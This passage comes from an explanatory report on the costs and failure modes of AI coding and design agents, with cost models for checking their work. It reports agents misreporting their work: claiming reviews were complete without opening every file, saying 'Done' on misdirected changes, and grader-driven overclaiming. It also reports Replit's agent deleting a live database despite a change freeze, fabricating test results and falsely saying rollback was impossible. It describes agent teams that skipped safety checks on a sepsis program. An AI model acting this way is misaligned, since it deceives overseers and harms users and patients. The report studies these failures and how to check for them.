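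Presentation may also raise some GDPval scores. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did much better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides than on plain text. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat formatting influenced the graders even when the content was no better. This could be an advantage, since clients like neat documents too, but it would be a problem if a tidy layout kept graders from noticing a wrong figure.

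The highest GDPval score has risen since February. GPT-5.4 reached 83%, according to AI Prompt Packs' *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts Across 44 Professional Occupations*. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI did not include a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September. Newer models could well score higher, but GDPval has little room left to show improvement.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

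Brand and Burnham argue that even a 100% score on either benchmark would not show that AI can replace a whole profession. Both benchmarks give the agent exactly the information it needs, whereas an employee usually has to find the right files among many irrelevant ones, work out what the client really wants, and follow company policies that the request doesn't mention. If agents mastered the benchmark tasks, Brand and Burnham would expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

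This criticism applies less to the Remote Labor Index than to GDPval. A freelancer often starts with a brief and a folder of files, without knowing much about the client's business, but can usually ask the client questions. The tree-service company might say that it never removes healthy trees, or that the van in the second scene should be green. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who supplied each project also supplied its brief, and the researchers made sure that the brief contained enough information to finish the work. This removed much of the work of finding out what the client wanted.

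Leaving out conversation can also make the test harder for AI. Clients ask human freelancers for revisions, and they could ask an agent too. If the client told Fable 5 that the prongs looked crude, it might be able to fix them, and the second version might be acceptable. The index doesn't count such revisions, so it could understate how often a patient client would end up with usable work, though that client would be doing some of an art director's work.

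Epoch AI has since tested agents on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, which required the agents to gather context for themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than Fable 5, scored 65% on average. That is impressive for work that depends on knowing the organization, but the score measures how much of a rubric the agents satisfied, not the share of their deliverables that Epoch AI could have used. On a rubric, Fable 5's ring would earn credit for the right stone, the right metals and a complete set of files, and might lose only a few points for its prongs.

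## Confident errors and why they block substitution

Many of the early failures in the Remote Labor Index did little damage because they were obvious. A client who receives an empty file loses a few minutes and the price of the attempt, then tries again or hires someone. A confident error, a wrong result that looks correct or complete, does much more damage because the user gets no warning.

An agent's errors can cost far more when they are hard to detect, even if its success rate is the same. Suppose a studio has an agent build 100 booking pages and it gets 90% of them right. If the ten faulty pages don't load, the studio can run the agent again on those ten at perhaps $5 each, for a total of $50. If they look just like the others but sometimes give two customers the same slot, the studio can either pay a programmer $100 to examine each of the 100 pages, for a total of $10,000, or deliver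 them all and let ten shops discover the fault, which costs $20,000 if each shop loses $2,000.

Finding hidden errors also tends to require the kind of person the buyer hoped not to pay. The bicycle shop's owner, for example, would need a programmer to examine her booking page.

### Invented functions and packages

Models sometimes write code that relies on functions or packages that don't exist. An invented function usually does little harm, because the compiler rejects it or the program stops when it reaches that line. An invented package can be more dangerous. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If nobody has registered the name, the download fails and the programmer sees an error. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them.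 The download then succeeds, and the programmer sees no error. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

The best-known study, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same prompts and checked the package names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The one open model now did about as well as the commercial ones, but the lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in the earlier study.

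These rates overstate the danger. The models answered single prompts without tools, whereas an agent that runs its code would see the failed download and could correct the name. Attackers also have to register a name before it can hurt anyone. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, 25 had been registered as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

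### Code that passes its tests and breaks something else

An agent can add a feature, test it, see every test pass and still have broken another part of the program. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often this happens when nobody checks the work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left from the previous one. After each request, hidden tests checked the new feature and everything before it, but the agent never learned the results.

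The agents completed about 95% of requests when they started from the developers' own code, but only 51% of chains ended with a program that passed every test. The ten models ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. On average, 39% of chains contained no mistake along the way, close to the 36% expected from a 5% failure rate over 20 requests (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

For nearly every model, the most common mistake was breaking something unrelated to the request. For example, an agent that adds gift vouchers to the booking page might change how the program rounds prices and make the invoices wrong. Its voucher tests would still pass, and it would report that the work was done. In the experiment, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as other requests. Part of the increase came from harder requests, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage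 points less often when they started from the developers' code.

Tests that agents write for themselves offer weak protection against errors. In one case in *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers replaced an email function with one that did nothing and returned zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it covered only a mailbox with no new messages, where zero was the right answer. In *TensorBench* (2026), 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the agent's own tests. Existing tests are better but still miss many errors. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that 28% of changes by Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, were wrong even after the model had run the relevant test file and seen it pass.

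The agents could fix many of these mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta told them that verification had failed, without saying why, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. Doing this after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some things that had worked.

### Security flaws

A program with a security flaw can still do everything its owner asked. For example, a tool that imports documents may open ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder.

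Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real security flaws from existing software for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. For each flaw, they removed the surrounding code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, and asked agents to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and another tried the original attack.

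The six agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1% of tasks. So for every agent, about two-thirds or more of the working solutions failed the security tests.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so ordinary code probably has far fewer flaws. The results still show that the fact that code works is very weak evidence that it is secure. They don't show that agents write less secure software than people, since the original developers had made the same mistake in every one of these projects.

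*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved the security of web back ends that agents wrote from scratch. However, the shop owner would have to know to ask for this. The paper also found that in C and C++ projects, every agent tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, so an agent that extends an old program may spread the program's flaws.

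### False reports of finished work

Agents also misreport what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, such as deciding whether a payments program was ready for release. For each job, the researchers planted one to four defects in the folder of files to be reviewed. They compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

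By this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, so length doesn't explain the skipping. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so the rates are probably lower for easy work.

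Some false reports come from agents that have finished most of a job. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place and left the pull request it was supposed to update unchanged.

The best-known incident happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. It reportedly also produced made-up test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start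 guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

The agent's false statement about the rollback was harder to spot than the deletion of the database, which Lemkin could see and undo. Lemkin seems to have believed the statement at first, and the loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had not recovered the data anyway. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its reports more accurate.

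### Design files that are wrong underneath

A design can look right on screen but fail when someone tries to use the file. For example, the Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture came from an image generator instead of the 3D model. Such failures can be measured better in engineering design, because software can test whether a part is a valid solid and whether it fits another part.

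*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers use to make exact 3D models. Given 12 written descriptions, it produced 12 designs that met every listed requirement, though some had gaps or lacked mechanical connections that the list didn't mention. The researchers also asked it to turn 11 existing models into editable ones, in which the rest of the part adjusts correctly when someone changes a dimension. All 11 came back in an editable format, but only four were valid and survived all ten test changes. Three other jobs required several parts to fit together. One set assembled properly, one had overlapping parts, and one couldn't be assembled.

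These are small samples, but the cases came from real engineering practice. An editing fault may also stay hidden until a customer orders a different size. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) describes a part in which the setting for the radius of a flange (a flat rim) also moved the ring of bolt holes. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the correct design. Across eight older AI models, 58.1% of the designs that ran broke at least one requirement.

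AI-built websites also have errors that are easy to miss. *VISTA* (2026) tested web applications from 12 systems and found that 90.1% had at least one control, such as a button, that didn't respond. A screenshot wouldn't show this fault. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) examined 90 sites built by agents and found an average of 80 accessibility violations per site. Most were repeats, since each site broke only three or four different rules. Blind testers confirmed the problems, which a sighted owner may never notice.

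### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Software package names are partly like birthdays, because a sensible-sounding name may not belong to a real package.

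Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model is 30% confident in an answer. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess averages 0.3 points, while "I don't know" gets nothing. Guessing is the better choice even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so "I don't know" scores higher.

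Test designers can set the penalty for wrong answers so that guessing improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points sets that threshold at *t*. A one-point penalty sets it at 50%, and a nine-point penalty sets it at 90%.

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". They want benchmark instructions to state a penalty for wrong answers, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while the main tests still rewarded guessing.

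The arithmetic is sound, but whether it explains how models behave depends on how strongly developers train them to do well on such tests. The researchers argue that this training pressure is strong but don't measure it. The argument also covers only cases where a model is uncertain, so it can't easily explain why an agent reports having read a file it never opened, since the agent's own record shows which files it opened.

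Training against imperfect tests is a more likely cause of false reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't tell a complete review from an incomplete one reported as complete, both earn the same reward, and the incomplete one takes less work. A report that admits a gap might even score lower. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Even so, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

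### Can agents tell when they are wrong?

Confident errors would matter less if agents gave a reliable estimate of their chance of being right. The studio could then check only the doubtful pages. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Calibration error measures how far a system falls short of this. Suppose an agent gives ten answers and states its confidence in each:

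| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 40 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 percentage points.

This agent's answers at 90% confidence are also no more likely to be right than its answers at 60%. If it reported 50% confidence every time, its calibration error would fall to zero, but the studio still wouldn't know which answers to check. A useful estimate has to be higher for successes than for failures, and it should cover the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the chance that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far, because an agent can take many sensible steps and still fail.

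In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then looked at each finished solution and estimated the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

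The estimates were also nearly useless for telling good solutions from bad ones. Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would discard the new information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered confidence in right and wrong solutions by about the same amount, so the estimates were no better at telling them apart.

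Newer models succeed more often, but they don't seem much better at judging finished work. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject 2,180 solutions, half of which were wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The test was hard because an agent had already submitted every wrong solution as finished, but those are the errors a reviewer most needs to catch.

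### People make confident errors too

Confident errors don't by themselves rule out replacing people with AI, since a freelancer can also deliver a booking page that double-books and believe it works. But even at the same error rate, an AI agent's mistakes give more reason for worry.

Agents produce far more work than a human programmer. Suppose a programmer writes 500 lines a week and leaves one hidden fault in every 1,000 lines, or one every two weeks. When GitHub rewrote its Copilot software, it added about 55,000 lines a week. At the same error rate, it would add 55 faults a week. A reviewer who could keep up with one programmer would not have time to find most of them.

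Different AI agents are also more likely than different people to make the same mistakes. If two people each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. AI models fall somewhere in between. Churilov tested five models and found 104 package names that all five invented. These made up about 5% of the invented names but 42% of the times a model used one, so an attacker who registers a single name could reach customers of several AI companies. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, 16% of the 280 chains defeated all ten models on the first attempt. If the failures had been unrelated, fewer than one chain would have done so. Some of this overlap must come from hard tasks that would defeat several people as well. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found similar insecure repairs from seven agent frameworks,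 probably in part because they shared a model and instructions. Running a second copy of an agent is therefore a poorer check than hiring a second person with different training.

People can also be held responsible. A freelancer whose booking page allows double bookings may have to fix it for free and may lose the client. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the freelancer loses points for a wrong answer, and so has a reason to test the page carefully and mention any doubts before delivering it. An agent loses nothing when a customer finds the fault, and whoever accepted its work has to deal with the consequences. A buyer who wants someone to answer for the result still has to pay a person or a company, even if an agent does all the building.

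## What it costs to check AI work

Most buyers will want someone to check an agent's work before they accept it. The work may cost $5 and the check $50. Whether AI saves money then depends more on the cost of the check and of any missed errors than on the cost of the work.

### When AI is cheaper than a person

Suppose the owner of the bicycle repair shop wants to sell gift vouchers on her booking page, and a programmer would charge $200 to add them. If she asks an agent instead, her cost depends on six quantities:

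- *a*, the price of the agent's attempt
- *v*, the cost of checking the result
- *p*, the chance that the result is right
- *m*, the chance that the check misses an error
- *r*, the cost of repairing an error that the check catches
- *L*, the loss from an error that the check misses

She pays *a* and *v* every time. If the result is right, she pays nothing more. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the check either catches the error and she pays *r*, or misses it and she loses *L*. A wrong result therefore adds (1 − *m*)*r* + *mL* on average. With *H* as the cost of having a person do the task, AI is cheaper when

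*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*r* + *mL*] < *H*

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The agent's attempt costs $5, and a programmer's check costs $50. The agent gets 80% of such jobs right, and the programmer misses 10% of errors. If the programmer catches an error, the owner pays the programmer the full $200 to do the job properly. If the programmer misses one, wrong invoices cost the owner $2,000. The AI route then costs 5 + 50 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2,000) = $131 on average.

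| Route | If a missed error costs $2,000 | If a missed error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, with the check | $131 | $291 |
| Agent, without the check | $405 | $2,005 |
| Programmer | $200 | $200 |

The agent has the same success rate in both columns, but the owner should hire the programmer when the loss is larger. The two options cost the same when the loss is $5,450. Skipping the check saves $50 but is still a bad idea, because one job in five then ends in the full loss.

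With the smaller loss, the check is worth an average of $324 per job to her, because in 18% of jobs it turns a $2,000 loss into a $200 repair. It becomes worth less as the agent improves, since it catches fewer errors. She could stop checking once the agent got about 97% of these jobs right, or 99.4% with the larger loss. Until then, she has to pay for the check on every job, including those where the work is fine.

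The check also has to catch enough errors for the AI route to cost no more than the programmer. It can miss up to 29% of them with the smaller loss, but only about 5% with the larger one.

The comparison so far assumes that the programmer makes no mistakes. To allow for human error, the owner can use the same formula with the programmer's $200 fee in place of the agent's $5. Suppose the programmer gets 95% of these jobs right and the owner pays for the same check and repairs. With the larger loss of $10,000, hiring the programmer costs 200 + 50 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000) = $309. The agent is now slightly cheaper at $291, although it fails four times as often. If the programmer repaired mistakes for free and covered half of any loss, the cost would drop to $275, making the programmer cheaper again.

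### Trials of how much time AI saves

The owner can see the agent's price and the programmer's fee on an invoice. Checking and repair mostly take somebody's time, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves or adds. The clearest evidence of this is dated because it comes from the AI tools of early 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%,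 and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Checking was part of the reason the programmers were slower with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most of them reported making major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, or about 11 of the 119 minutes they would spend on a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add than in unfamiliar code. The trial is weak evidence about today's much better models, but programmers could easily go on misjudging how long their work takes as models improve. Someone who thinks a job took 80 minutes when it took 119 will greatly underestimate the time spent on checking and repair.

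METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the trial's results were unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore tended to lose the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Participants who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

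In METR's (2026) raw data, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both estimates are also compatible with AI having slowed them down by as much as 9%. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, explored how much larger they could be. The overall saving in the data was 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favorable cases in the sample, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to lean towards a large effect, so the 20% is a rough test of how much the missing tasks and developers could matter, not an estimate of the true saving.

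A trial that gives everyone AI can include people who refuse to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of speeding up a script that trains an AI model. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

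The pilot compares two models and has no group without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand. Multiplying the pilot's figure of 1.8 by one from the earlier trials would mix different people and tasks. The job was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a script. Gains may be smaller on work that needs careful reading.

### The load on reviewers

A team that produces more code needs more checks, even if each check takes no more work than before. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year and that the typical change a person submitted roughly doubled in length. Together, those figures would mean about three times as many lines for each developer's colleagues to read. More than 80% of the growth came from agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours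 fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

Meta is not unusual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored that survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in the result.

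Records of what reviewers did are better evidence than their opinions, and both support the same conclusion. Chen and Stratton's study, which found that reviewers took longer once firms adopted agents, now covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites it as support for the view that programmers now produce code faster than they can read it. *Agentic Code Review* reports a much larger figure from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers and found that the median review took 441.5% longer in teams that used AI heavily. Average review time only roughly doubled in the same data, so the two Faros figures must measure different things, and the larger one is a poor guide to how many extra hours people spend.

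When reviewers run out of time, they can let the queue grow or check less carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of less careful checking in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, reviewers were commenting on AI-assisted pull requests at 36% of the early 2024 rate, and on pull requests without detectable AI use at 46% of it. About 80% of pull requests without AI got a formal review from someone other than the author, but the share was below 30% among the heaviest users of agents, whom the paper calls fleet operators. In terms of the cost condition, these projects kept *v* down by letting *m* rise. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems, but that wouldn't explain why so many changes got no formal review from anyone but the author.

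The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who has to check the result. In January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of security bugs, because low-quality AI-written reports were taking up its maintainers' time and few led to a real fix. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) cites this as an example of a wider problem. The sender only has to produce the report and may collect a reward, while the maintainers have to check it. The sender therefore has little reason to care whether the report has an 80% or a 2% chance of being correct.

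#### Do people catch the errors?

The number of errors human reviewers miss matters more to the cost condition than how busy they are, but there is less evidence on it. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing people were to accept a change that had passed its automated tests without asking for more explanation. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's work and 19.7% an AI's. The survey's design may explain part of that gap, since the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. Still, many reviewers evidently trust passing tests less when AI wrote the code.

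AI help doesn't necessarily make reviewers better at finding serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with an AI-written review beside them. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. The AI's comments had steered their attention towards the points it raised. Time spent on minor comments leaves less time to find serious errors, such as vouchers that make the invoices wrong.

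### Tests and proofs

Automated tests are the cheapest way to check most software because they can run thousands of times for almost nothing. But somebody has to write the tests and decide what the right answers are, and the tests miss any error they don't cover.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a sense of how often that happens. It examines patches (proposed fixes) that 39 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a version of the programming benchmark whose tests people had screened for fairness. Of the 14,446 patches that passed those tests, a stronger set called SWE-ABS rejected 2,682, or 18.6%. The chance that a patch is right after passing the first tests is therefore close to the 80% in the voucher example, and those tests can't detect the remaining errors.

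The 18.6% is probably too high, because the stronger tests can also be wrong. They are based on the official fix for each bug, and some check for details that nobody asked for, such as the exact wording of a message. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected and judged eight of them correct. Overly strict tests also cost money, because somebody pays to repair work that was already good enough, and the cost condition leaves this out. If a check wrongly rejected 10% of good results in the voucher example, and each rejection led to a $200 repair, the average cost would rise by $16.

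With a machine-checked proof, like those for the 123 libraries, *m* is effectively zero for errors that the theorem rules out and 1 for all others. The owner could ask for a proof that the voucher code calculates prices correctly, but she would first have to write down exactly what every price should be, including when a customer uses half a voucher and cancels. That is much of the thinking she wanted to pay someone else to do, and any mistake in her rules would become part of the theorem.

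### A second model as critic

A second model can review work that has no tests or specification, and it costs very little. The Remote Labor Index uses this method in its worker-critic loop. The risk is that the reviewing model will be too generous, as the Index's automated judge was.

Shen and colleagues measured the risk for code. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the same 90 patches for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. All the patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, and they worked at low, medium or high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. These are the results at high effort:

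| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, out of 55 | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.01 |

This is much better than the near-chance judgments in Cuadron and Gupta's test, though the two sets of code differ. It is still a weak filter. If one patch in six is wrong, as among the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, keeping only the patches Opus accepts raises the share that are correct from 83% to 91%. Opus accepted 67% of wrong patches at low effort and 47% at medium, but high effort caught only one more wrong patch than medium.

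The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required what the failing test checks, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which builds this kind of review into its software, but this gives little reason to doubt the result because it is unflattering to the product.

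In the voucher example, replacing the programmer's $50 check with a 12-cent AI review that misses 45% of errors raises the average cost from $131 to $207, slightly more than hiring the programmer to do the whole job. The 45% somewhat overstates how much the AI would miss, because it applies to errors that had already got past a set of tests, and the AI would catch more of the obvious ones. It makes more sense to use both checks, with the AI review first. That would cut the average cost to about $111 if the two missed unrelated errors, but would save nothing if the AI caught only errors that the programmer would have caught anyway.

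An AI reviewer seems to catch errors more reliably when the code alone reveals them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a handful of short functions. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a search that stops one step early, in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that broke a business rule ranged from 0% to 100%. One function calculated a rate by the wrong method, and in all five runs Claude criticized something else and said the calculation was correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little. The pattern is plausible, though, because a reviewer can spot a loop that ends too soon by reading the booking page's code, but can't know that the shop closes on Mondays unless somebody has written that down.

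AI review hasn't clearly reduced people's workload either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests, possibly because the people with the longest queues were the first to try it. Xu and colleagues used data over time, which reduces this problem, to compare 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people went through slightly faster, while those from automated accounts, mostly simple bots rather than AI agents, took longer. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, so some may have done so because their projects were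 already getting busier, but faster reviews may well have encouraged people to submit more code too.

### Teams of agents that check less

Companies increasingly give large jobs to teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that eight agents can notice fewer problems than one.

In one experiment, AI agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both on these data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of agents, with one manager and eight programmers all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59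 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small with two weaker models.

This may be because agents in teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data and to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Each agent had its own part to write and tended to treat the whole program as somebody else's concern, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. These lapses statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though the exact figure is somewhat uncertain because an AI model labeled the behavior from the agents' records. In a second experiment, on a program that recommends news articles, the gap was smaller and the lapses explained it less well.

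The experiments used only Claude models and deliberately set conflicting goals, so a team that missed more sepsis cases also saved money. Teams might look harder for ordinary bugs, which bring no such benefit. Still, the results suggest that adding more agents may not lower *m*. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole program.

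Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file, worked better, particularly when the manager also wrote down what "safe" meant before dividing up the job. With both measures, teams building the sepsis program did about as well as a single agent on all five models, and teams building the news recommender came close on four of the five.

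## How to measure success that repeats

In the voucher example, the owner could compare an agent with a programmer because *p*, the chance that the agent's result is right, was given. In practice, someone has to measure *p*. One successful run is possible at almost any value of *p*, and even an accurate average success rate doesn't show whether the agent keeps failing at the same jobs.

### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

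An agent's average success rate is the share of its runs that succeed. If it attempts 20 tasks five times each and 80 of the 100 runs succeed, its average is 80%.

Researchers use two other measures to describe what happens when an agent repeats a task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and doesn't depend on the others, then

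pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

For a single attempt, both equal *p*. They move apart quickly as the number of attempts grows:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of 5 succeeds | All 5 succeed | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95.1% | 60.5% |
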